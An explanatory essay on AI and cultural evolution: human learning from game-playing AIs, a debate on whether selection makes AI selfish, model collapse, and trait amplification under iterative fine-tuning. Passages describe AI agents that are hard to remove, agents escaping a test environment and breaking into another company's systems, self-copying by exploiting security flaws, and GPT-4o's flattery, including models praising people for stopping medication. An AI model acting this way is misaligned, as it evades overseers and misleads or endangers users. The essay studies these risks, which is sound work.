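Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, by playing itself 4.9 million times in three days. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 300 years of Go matches, in which players increasingly chose the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. This suggests that players learned by practising with programs as well as by watching famous matches.

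Some changes in Go style can be explained without AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than four centuries of professional games, and some recent openings look less strange against that history. People also haven't caught up with the best Go programs. Lantz's *go lives* discusses a three-game match between the top player Shin Jinseo and KataGo, a superhuman program. Shin won two games, but he had a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start.

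Chess also provides some evidence. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Lisa Schut and others extracted strategic ideas from an AI system. Grandmasters could apply these ideas after seeing the system use them in a few examples. However, grandmasters learn chess unusually well, and learning an idea from a machine is not the same as passing it on to other people.

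Go and chess players can also return to the program whenever they like, so their progress doesn't show whether people would keep what they had learned if the program were gone.

### A gain that faded

In a 2022 study, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 177 people and a game on a network of six positions. Each position led to two others, and each move changed the player's score by +140, +20, −20 or −100 points. Players could see the whole network. They watched the previous player's eight moves and then had 15 seconds to enter eight of their own. The researchers arranged the games in chains of eight players and ran two chains on each of 800 networks. One chain had only people, and in the other an algorithm took the second turn.

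People tend to dismiss a route once they see a large loss, even if a larger reward lies beyond it. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency, but tuned it to score about as well as a person overall. The algorithm could help most on the half of the networks where caution lowered people's scores. If its own solution would have scored lower than the previous player's, it repeated that player's moves instead.

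On the networks that punished caution, the person who played right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. Without the algorithm, people improved by only 3.9 points per generation on these networks, so the gain was worth about eight generations of progress. But the next person gained only 13 points (95% confidence interval: −2 to 29), and the researchers found no benefit after that.

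Players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with the same score. They didn't know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain why the algorithm's contribution was lost. Players in the human chains also copied less from solutions that contained large losses. Caution therefore worked as an attractor, a state toward which repeated copying tends from many different starting points. Each player moved partway back toward it, until nothing remained of the algorithm's contribution.

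### A discovery that lasted

The researchers suspected that people might keep a machine's discovery if they could choose whom to copy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution* describes their plan for a follow-up in which groups would replace the single players in each chain. The resulting 2025 study by Brinkmann and colleagues involved 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that.

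From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched this person or machine solve four networks, repeated each solution and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions. Because every network was new, players had to learn a general strategy rather than memorise a route.

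The best strategy was again to accept early losses. A player who avoided them could earn at most 2,000 points in ten moves, at 200 per move. A player who lost 50 points on each of the first three moves could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650. None of the 195 people in the first generation found this strategy, but the machine found it after about five minutes of trial and error.

In all 15 populations that started with machines, someone in the next generation learned the strategy, and in nine, someone was still using it at the end. In the 15 populations without machines, only one person discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. About 40% of the people in the machine populations described the strategy in their own words after learning from someone else, which means many understood what they were doing.

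The benefit of the discovery still shrank as it passed from person to person. Populations that had started with machines scored about 405 points more than the others in the generation right after the machines, but only 229 more three generations later. A population counted as having kept the strategy if even one person in it averaged more than 2,000 points. Six of the 15 populations lost it in three rounds of copying, or about 16% a round. At that rate, only about one in ten would still have it after ten more rounds. Larger populations would probably keep it longer, as in Henrich's model.

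Unlike in the earlier experiment, people in the 2025 experiment chose whom to copy. There were also more machines, and the new strategy worked on every network. We can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered most. In the researchers' simulation, though, the benefit of having machines in the first generation disappeared if later players copied someone at random instead of the best performer, which supports their idea that choice was important.

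The researchers also adjusted the task carefully. In pilot studies, people found the easier strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. A machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better than what they already do. The experiment shows that such discoveries can exist, but not how common they are outside a game designed to contain one.

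AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, falls outside this range. It solves a problem that people had worked on for decades without success, but it hasn't given biologists a new intuition in the way AlphaGo did for Go players. Scientists can still use its predictions, and may come to put more effort into collecting data for such systems than into developing theories that people can learn. The knowledge in those systems would last only as long as someone kept them working.

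### Whether AI can be a role model

Laine doubts that people can learn from AIs as they learn from those they admire. He thinks the instinct to imitate prestigious people probably responds only to humans. Imitation also works best when the role model wants the same things as the learner. Someone who copied a successful alien farmer might grow crops that no human could eat. It is also risky to imitate anyone with much greater abilities. For example, a beginner who tries an expert's skateboard trick may be badly hurt.

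In the 2025 experiment, 90% of players in the generation after the machines chose to learn from one. This doesn't contradict him, because the experiment removed all three of the difficulties he describes. Players saw scores without knowing who was a machine, everyone wanted points, and people could make any move that a machine could. The result shows that people will learn from AI when they can judge its success by their own standards, but not that they can safely imitate how an AI lives or what it values.

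Laine also worries that AI could weaken the influence of existing human role models. If machines did most science, fewer young people might look up to the physicist Richard Feynman and pick up his curiosity and irreverence. If success depended mostly on working well with AI, successful people might have fewer qualities worth copying. Something similar may be happening in Bukama, the Fijian resort village where prestige seems to have shifted from wise women to people in business.

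### Imitation and innovation

A culture has to discover things as well as preserve them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell regard large language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. On this view, models give people access to what others have discovered, but don't explore the world and test ideas against it as a child or a scientist does. If so, an AI could teach existing knowledge very well but add little to it.

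Brinkmann and colleagues draw a similar contrast in *Machine culture*. AlphaGo Zero could depart from human tradition because it learned by trial and error, while language models learn mainly by reproducing what people have written. But the paper adds that new combinations of old ideas can also be innovations. A model trained on the work of two communities that never read each other's writing could connect their ideas, even without an expert's understanding of either field.

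The objection is also strongest against models that learn only from text. Developers can train a language model by trial and error too, for example by rewarding it when its code passes a test. A model working as an agent can run a program, detect that it fails and try something else, so it learns from a result that no person wrote down. Gopnik and Farrell's view therefore depends less on whether a system is a language model than on whether it has some way to detect its errors.

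Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can innovate, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Until a computer or an independent mathematician has checked a proof, a company's announcement of it is only a claim about the company's own product. A checked proof of something nobody had proved before is evidence that AI can innovate, even if it uses only known techniques, since mathematicians also build new proofs from old techniques. If people chose the problem, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

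A new proof also adds more to human culture if people can learn from it. Mathematicians often value a proof for a method they can use elsewhere. If a proof is correct but too long for anyone to follow, they can rely on the result but may need AI to develop the idea further.

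## The case that developers, not selection, shape what AI carries

AI companies choose the training data, test each model and decide when to release or withdraw it, so they strongly influence the knowledge and values their systems pass on. If that control is strong enough, the harmful variants that Kulveit fears may never spread. Philosophers and biologists have debated this mainly by asking whether competition will make AI selfish regardless of what developers want.

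### Why competition might favour selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI over people. He relied on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which are essentially those in the example of hunters' arrows. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble the ones they replace, and some versions spread more than others because companies adopt and imitate whatever works best.

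Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so it may earn less and fewer companies may copy it. An agent that a business can't easily do without will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

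Even a small survival advantage could make a trait common. Suppose that 1% of the agents in an industry are hard to remove. Each month, managers keep 95% of these agents and 90% of the others, then replace the ones they removed with copies of the agents they kept. After 85 months, or about seven years, half the agents are hard to remove, although no manager wanted this.

### Breeding dogs and building AI

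The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but consider them a bare minimum. Dog breeding meets them too, yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating. Selfishness usually helps an animal that has to survive and find mates by itself, but it can ruin an animal's chances of reproducing when its owner controls breeding.

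Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction greatly affects which traits result, even though it doesn't affect whether selection occurs. They define domestication as human control over reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. AI is more clearly domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

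In the agent example, inspectors could reverse the result by finding and removing at least 5.3% of the hard-to-remove agents each month, which would cancel those agents' advantage at the monthly review. Developers can miss some bad agents, but they need to recognise the trait and want to remove it.

Domestication doesn't make AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich argue only that such systems would not turn selfish by default.

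They apply the same reasoning to culture. Treating ideas as things that copy themselves helps explain superstitions and catchy tunes, which people pick up without much thought, but it explains less about a legal code, which people deliberately write and revise. If developers examine what their models pass on as carefully as lawmakers examine a code, Kulveit's comparison between ideas and pathogens is much weaker.

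But developers can control which models get built without controlling what culture those models pass on, just as a breeder can decide which dogs mate without deciding what the dogs learn from each other. AI agents can pass on a variant through messages and memory files without anyone building a new model, so Boudry and Friederich's argument is strongest for variants that reach AI through training.

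### Why flying became safer

Rival companies may still end up with products that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer despite fierce competition. Passengers want safe flights, regulators investigate accidents, and a bad safety record can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

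Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from reactors and aeroplanes in two ways. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known ways it could fail. Engineers also understand the inside of an AI model much less well than they understand an aeroplane. But Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers managed for millennia without knowing about genes, though they sometimes had unpleasant surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

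Aviation is a good precedent for harms that customers notice and dislike, such as plane crashes. But customers may give excellent reviews to an AI companion that isolates them, or an assistant that always agrees with them, even as it harms them. In those cases, competition for customers would work against safety unless regulators or developers intervened.

### When there are many breeders

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. They think some current methods are moving toward ecosystem settings. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that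 largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right about who sets the tests, but traits that the tests don't measure can still change without anyone choosing them.

Müller and colleagues also object that developers are not the only breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour those that attack well. Boudry compares this to the way thousands of people bred crops and dogs without any central plan. He expects many breeders with different tastes to pull AI in different directions, as dog breeders did, which would make it harder for one selfish type to take over.

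This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but accepting it means giving up much of the claim that developers are in charge. In his 2025 essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry counts consumers and regulators among the people who select AI, alongside designers and programmers. A trait could therefore come from human choices without any developer having chosen it. Darwin described a similar process, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed. Millions of users choosing the more agreeable chatbot could change AI in the same way. Boudry accepts that selection for engagement may cause social harm, and compares it to companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

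### Traits that breeders can't see

Breeding sheep for better wool doesn't make them better at escaping. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because people select it for intelligence, which may help it escape their control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so Boudry's example is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

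A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* raised a more relevant case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that we should be less confident in developers' control over AI. It is much weaker evidence for Hendrycks's theory, because AI agents can break rules even if generations of selection haven't made them selfish.

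Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points out that breeders also see only what an AI does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model, about 10,000 of them will go badly wrong.

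Boudry grants that people will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, but notes that dog breeders always did the same. The comparison is less reassuring because every copy of a model may have the same hidden flaw on the day it is released, while a flawed dog is only one animal.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A small test of this dispute came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model was praising almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said in public posts that the model had also been encouraging people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

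According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Training can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose a frank answer has a quality of 8 out of 10 and pleases 60% of users, while a flattering one has a quality of 7 and pleases 80%. Training scores each answer by adding a bonus to its quality, equal to the share of users who approve times a fixed number of points. If that number is 4, the frank answer scores higher, at 10.4 to 10.2. If it is 6, the flattering answer does, at 11.8 to 11.6.

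The new version had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's launch checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the version because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Boudry and Friederich could fairly cite the episode as an example of domestication. OpenAI itself had introduced the thumbs-up reward. Within days of seeing the results, it replaced the model for hundreds of millions of people, faster than any dog breeder could correct a mistake.

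Their critics could cite the same episode just as fairly. Users approved one answer at a time, and their approval strengthened a trait that OpenAI hadn't chosen, flattery. OpenAI's safeguard then failed because popularity outweighed the testers' doubts. The company regained control partly because the flattery was so obvious that people joked about it. Milder flattery might have pleased users just as much and remained in the model.

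The episode also weakens one of Boudry's later arguments. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that deception requires someone or something that stands to gain from it, and that a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But GPT-4o didn't need to gain anything from flattering people. Flattering answers won approval, and training made them more common. A cultural variant can spread even if its carrier gains nothing from spreading it.

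Raymond Douglas, a researcher who worked with Kulveit on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has pointed out that the problem was also manageable because, fortunately, GPT-4o was a closed model that OpenAI could shut off. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. Even with a closed model, customers can make withdrawal difficult. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until the following year.

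### Selection and prediction

Douglas's *Optimisation* helps describe what happened by distinguishing two reasons something may be very good at achieving a result. It may be following predictions about what will work, or it may be what remains after selection. A hacker breaks into a computer by predicting how it will respond. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to a drug because the drug kills the bacteria that aren't resistant, and no bacterium needs to understand the drug.

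Douglas warns against confusing prediction with selection. Something that predicts can often adapt its plan to new circumstances, but a trait produced by selection may work badly outside the conditions that favoured it. Our appetites helped our ancestors survive, but now lead people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Selection can also produce a result that nobody intended. People who miss this tend to look for a culprit or assume that someone could decide to stop.

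Many cases mix prediction and selection, and Douglas puts dog breeding among them. In one commenter's example, the organiser of an art contest predicts that it will find good art, the contest selects among the entries, and the artists try to predict what the judges will like. OpenAI was in the organiser's position when it predicted that user feedback would improve the model, but the feedback selected for flattery.

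Language models learn mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's weights to reduce its errors. Another commenter objected that this is not a kind of selection, because it involves no population of competing models and no culling. Others replied that it resembles natural selection because it chooses among possible small changes with little or no foresight. Whether training counts as selection matters less than whether developers can foresee its results, and OpenAI did not foresee them in April 2025.

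In a discussion about AI personas that seem to spread with users' help, Douglas described a middle case between blind evolution and careful planning. Founders of religions may try to attract followers, but what survives depends largely on which of many partly accidental variations happen to catch on. He tentatively expects the same of ideas that spread through AI. A clever AI might plan how to spread an idea, but its plans would be only a small part of what many AIs and people try.

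The same thing can happen among companies that plan everything. Suppose ten companies each carefully design a persona and never change it. Five are more agreeable and keep 90% of their users each year, while the others keep 80%. If both groups start with the same number of users and nobody new joins, the agreeable personas have twice as many users after six years. Selection has then determined which personas most people talk to, even though developers designed all of them.

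Boudry might accurately call this breeding by customers. But a company that objected to the trend could change only its own AI's persona, and would lose users by doing so. So even if every developer designs its AI carefully, the overall result can still be one that none of them would have chosen.

### Could AI's values simply stay the same?

The sceptic also argues that even strong selection needs variation, which AI can avoid in a way that people can't. Every child has to learn a culture afresh, and learns it a little differently. A computer can compare a copied model with the original, number by number, and copy it again if it finds an error. A developer could keep the original for a century, clear every agent's memory after each task, and restart any agent that began to behave oddly.

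If every AI held identical values, competition would have no differences to act on, as the Price equation implies, and cultural change among AIs would largely stop. One commenter on Kulveit's Xhosa essay hoped for something like this. Boudry and Friederich suggest another route to stability, asking why AIs much cleverer than people would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own development.

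However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because it responds to what it reads and may apply an old value in an unexpected way when circumstances change. Clearing its memory would help, but customers often want an assistant that remembers them. Companies also replace their models frequently, and each new model has to learn its values again. If each new version kept 99% of the previous one's values, about 82% of the original values would remain after 20 replacements.

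Permanently fixing a model's values also makes sense only if they are worth keeping and the developer can check them. If OpenAI had permanently fixed GPT-4o's values on 26 April 2025, it would have preserved the model's flattery. A developer would have to find such faults beforehand, using the same tests of outward behaviour that can miss rare failures. Fixing values early would also preserve mistakes that nobody yet recognises.

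Clever AIs also wouldn't necessarily control their shared future. People can plan too, but their separate plans don't add up to a plan for the whole culture, which is why Hanson's cultural drift is a problem. A single AI that directed all the others might avoid this, but many AIs working for rival owners would face the same difficulty as people.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers of powerful agents to keep a history of each system's instructions, memories, tools and modifications. Such records would help show whether developers are in control. If they are, researchers should usually be able to trace a widespread trait to a decision that some developer made and would defend. The critics' case would be stronger if the same trait kept appearing at several companies that had all tried to remove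 it.

Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that models have been scoring better on tests of whether they behave as intended. This supports the sceptic, but companies can raise a score by training models to pass the test. A lasting fall in flattery in ordinary conversations would be more convincing, if outsiders measured it and it held even where users preferred flattering answers. If flattery returned whenever companies paid more attention to user approval, that would favour the critics.

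Public models offer another test. If Boudry is right that AI has many breeders, the versions people copy most should differ as widely as dog breeds. If his critics are right that demand for engagement dominates, versions made for different purposes should become similarly flattering or hard to stop using.

Boudry and Friederich also say they would change their minds about the larger danger if AI reproduced and competed without human supervision, since they agree with Hendrycks that it could then become dangerously selfish. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues recognise that copying alone is not evolution. The decisive evidence would be copies outside anyone's control that differed from one another, passed on those differences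 and multiplied at different rates because of them.

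## Does training on AI output strengthen a trait or wear it away?

Training AI models on text written by earlier models could cause model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then quality. It could also strengthen or weaken a particular trait, such as flattery or gloom. Either effect can happen without the other; for example, a model can become more flattering without losing vocabulary.

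### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve. Suppose hunters' arrows average 80 cm in length, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A program measures 100 arrows, calculates their average and variance (the standard deviation squared), and keeps only the bell curve that these two numbers describe. It then draws 100 made-up lengths from the curve, and a second program fits a new curve to those. Each later program fits its curve to lengths drawn from the previous one, so only the first program measures real arrows.

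If *n* is the number of lengths in each generation, the variance changes like this on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With a sample of 100 lengths, the variance shrinks by 1% a generation, because the lengths in a sample are slightly closer to their own average than to the true average. After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance remains (0.99 to the power of 100). Very long and very short arrows, the tails of the curve, become rare first.

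Most runs keep less variance than this average, because a few runs that stay wide pull it up. In the median run, about 13% of the variance remains. Statisticians often correct for the shrinkage by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that even with this correction, the curve eventually narrows to a single value.

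They also show that collapse is slow when samples are large. With a million arrows in each generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Words behave similarly if each generation copies their frequencies as accurately as it can. A word that appears 1,000 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of lasting 1,000 generations, while a word that appears once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

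Collapse can be much faster if the sampling is biased. Chatbots often give their more probable answers more often than a fair draw would, so rare answers become rarer with each generation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a simulation with biased sampling in which the variance collapsed rapidly even with 10,000 samples a generation. If the bias removes a tenth of the variance each generation, only 12% is left after 20 generations, however large the sample.

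The curve's average also moves. In the arrow example, it typically shifts by about half a centimetre in the first generation and is as likely to rise as to fall. Repeated copying can therefore change a trait by chance, but the trait needs something else pushing it to keep growing in one direction.

### Keeping the original data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, brought the idea to wide attention. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations.

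They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity rose again, though the models kept part of what they had learned. These later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some passages that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

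Throwing away all human text after one generation is an unusual way to train a model. On the web, new text mostly joins old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases using linear models, which predict a number by adding up weighted inputs. Each model learned from answers that earlier models had produced, with some random noise added. If *E* is the first model's error, the error after *n* generations is:

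replacing the data: *E* × *n*

keeping all the data: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum on the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth batch of data makes up a tenth of the total, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far as it would alone. Error is proportional to the square of that shift, so the tenth batch adds a hundredth as much error as the first. When developers replace the data instead of adding to it, every batch has its full effect.

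Keeping old data also makes the training set larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which developers discard the old data but generate enough new data each time to match the size of the accumulated set. In this case, the error grows slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger batches | Keep everything |
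|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error*

Synthetic data can also keep errors bounded if there is enough of it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that when a program estimates an average, doubling the amount of data in every generation limits the error to twice the original. But the tenth model would need 512 times as much data as the first, and correspondingly more computing.

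The researchers also trained language models on short stories for young children. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, error rose over the generations. By the eighth generation, one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". Models trained on the original stories and those of every earlier model did at least as well as the first model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping a good original source, whether or not people wrote it.

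Pictures of faces were a partial exception. Keeping all the data slowed the damage considerably, but the error still rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. A loop can therefore lose rare details while preserving most of the quality that people measure.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers now largely agree that repeatedly replacing real data with AI output leads to collapse, and that keeping real data prevents the worst of it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear models that error grows without limit when developers replace the data, but that the expected error stays bounded when they keep all of it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a fundamental difference. The arrow example supports this. If one of the 100 lengths in each generation comes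 from a newly measured arrow, the expected variance settles at about 66% of the original instead of falling to zero. With ten new arrows, it settles at about 95%. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continuing to include human data the standard remedy, and warns that models that rely on a few synthetic sources are more fragile than models that use many.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, because training on synthetic data had made the generator worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the generator had avoided collapse, because the error had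 stopped growing.

Schaeffer also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, so he is not neutral. His group considers catastrophic collapse unlikely under realistic conditions, but still sees the loss of rare content as a real threat that could disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that even a small fixed share of low-quality synthetic data can stop the fall in error that developers expect from adding data. Error then levels off at a minimum that more data can't reduce. In the paper's model, this minimum grows with the square of the synthetic share, so a training set with 10% synthetic data of this kind has a minimum 100 times as high as one with 1%. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because error can stay within a limit over many generations and still stop falling.

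People outside AI companies can't easily tell how far either result applies to leading models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the published evidence from recent models "mixed" and notes that most companies haven't disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out. To filter synthetic text, companies also need to recognise it, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse gave them no procedure for judging a collection of unlabelled text.

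Filtering by AI could make matters worse. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, asked people and six language models to score answers written by both. The models tended to overrate their own answers and undervalue those written by people. If companies use models like these to choose training data, human text could stay on the web but drop out of the training set, which would bring the loop closer to replacement.

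### Seven traits, copied again and again

Research on collapse measures how much of the original content survives, which doesn't tell us whether a slightly flattering model will have more flattering successors. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this directly. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

They studied seven traits:

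- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone much like that of the "spiral" personas
- misalignment, which they produced by training models on risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism, which they called "lucky"
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise
- pessimism about the share price of the chip company NVIDIA
- misanthropy, or cynicism about human nature

They first trained a model on a small set of seed examples that showed one of these traits. This model then wrote new text, the next model trained on that text, and so on. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each generation's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the seeded model. They chose 15 points to rule out ordinary noise in the scores.

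They used three kinds of training. Models imitated either chat answers or free-form documents, or they learned from pairs of answers to favour one over the other. This last method, direct preference optimisation, is a common part of post-training. The results also depended on whether each generation started from the original model or from its predecessor:

| Training | Starting point for each generation | Usual result |
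|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Trait fades or holds steady |
| Imitating documents | Original model | Trait fades or holds steady |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No clear amplification |
| Learning from preferences | Original model | Trait mostly holds steady |
| Learning from preferences | Previous model | Trait often grows |

With chat answers, whether a trait grew depended on small details. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per generation, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation. More data made traits more stable but not stronger. Bliss stayed at about the same level whether each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 examples, and in one test it persisted for at least 20 generations.

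The document experiments are closer to what happens when AI text on the web enters a later model's training data. The researchers tested only three traits this way, because the others were hard to define for documents. The trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest examples, the traits grew when each generation wrote 30 documents but not when it wrote 50.

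With so many trials, a few might pass the 15-point threshold by luck, so the researchers repeated some of the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same seeded model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness and 0 of 20 for lucky. When they also trained a new seeded model, it grew in only 1 of 170 runs. This last result probably understates how often amplification happens, because some seeded models barely acquired the trait the second time, so their successors had little to amplify. In the document experiments, amplification persisted under some changes to the training settings.

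### Why preference training is different

Traits grew reliably only when the same model went through repeated rounds of preference training. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones came from the original model, so training pushed the model toward its recent behaviour and away from its original behaviour. Over several rounds, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly changed. The lucky trait also grew under most settings.

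Suppose a round of preference training raises a trait by 6 points from wherever the model starts, and the original model scores 10. If every generation starts from the original model, each one scores 16. If each generation starts from its predecessor, the score rises to 16, then 22, then 28, and reaches 70 after ten rounds. In the experiments that trained from the original model, the trait grew only under one aggressive combination of settings, and it stopped growing after the second round.

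Traits didn't clearly grow when a single model kept imitating its own documents, so continuing from the previous model wasn't enough by itself to strengthen them. Imitation gives a model a fixed target, and copying usually loses something. Preference training instead pushes the model in a direction, and the target moves further in that direction each round.

The researchers built this direction into the experiment by always preferring the newest model's answers. They showed what would happen if users consistently favored one direction, but didn't test whether users do. User approval did help push GPT-4o toward flattery, but users may turn against a trait once it becomes extreme.

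### When a trait ruins its carrier

Amplified traits often made the models less coherent. The luckiest model ended up repeating emojis, a hopeless one apologised over and over, and a blissful one wrote in ever shorter sentences. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defence, because developers are unlikely to keep using a model that can no longer answer questions. In Kulveit's terms, such a trait is virulent toward the AIs that carry it, which limits its spread.

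The defence is weakest when a model stays fluent as a harmful trait grows, because customers could easily keep using it. After repeated preference training, models usually remained coherent as their traits grew, although their sentences became much shorter. Their word choice at first became less predictable, so the trait wasn't growing simply because the model had collapsed into one stock reply. In the chat experiments, some sycophantic models also stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

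These experiments are much simpler than commercial training. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, the preference experiments used one with 4 billion, and each generation trained on at most about a thousand examples. The models answered single questions instead of holding conversations, and no new human text entered the loop. The results are good evidence that training on AI text doesn't automatically amplify a trait, but weaker evidence about how often it would do so with a company's much larger and more varied training data.

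### Political bias and hidden signals

The results of an earlier experiment appear to conflict with these findings. Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on political documents it had written, and the model's political bias grew. Roe and colleagues didn't test political bias, and all of their models were newer than GPT-2 and most were larger, so their results don't disprove the GPT-2 finding.

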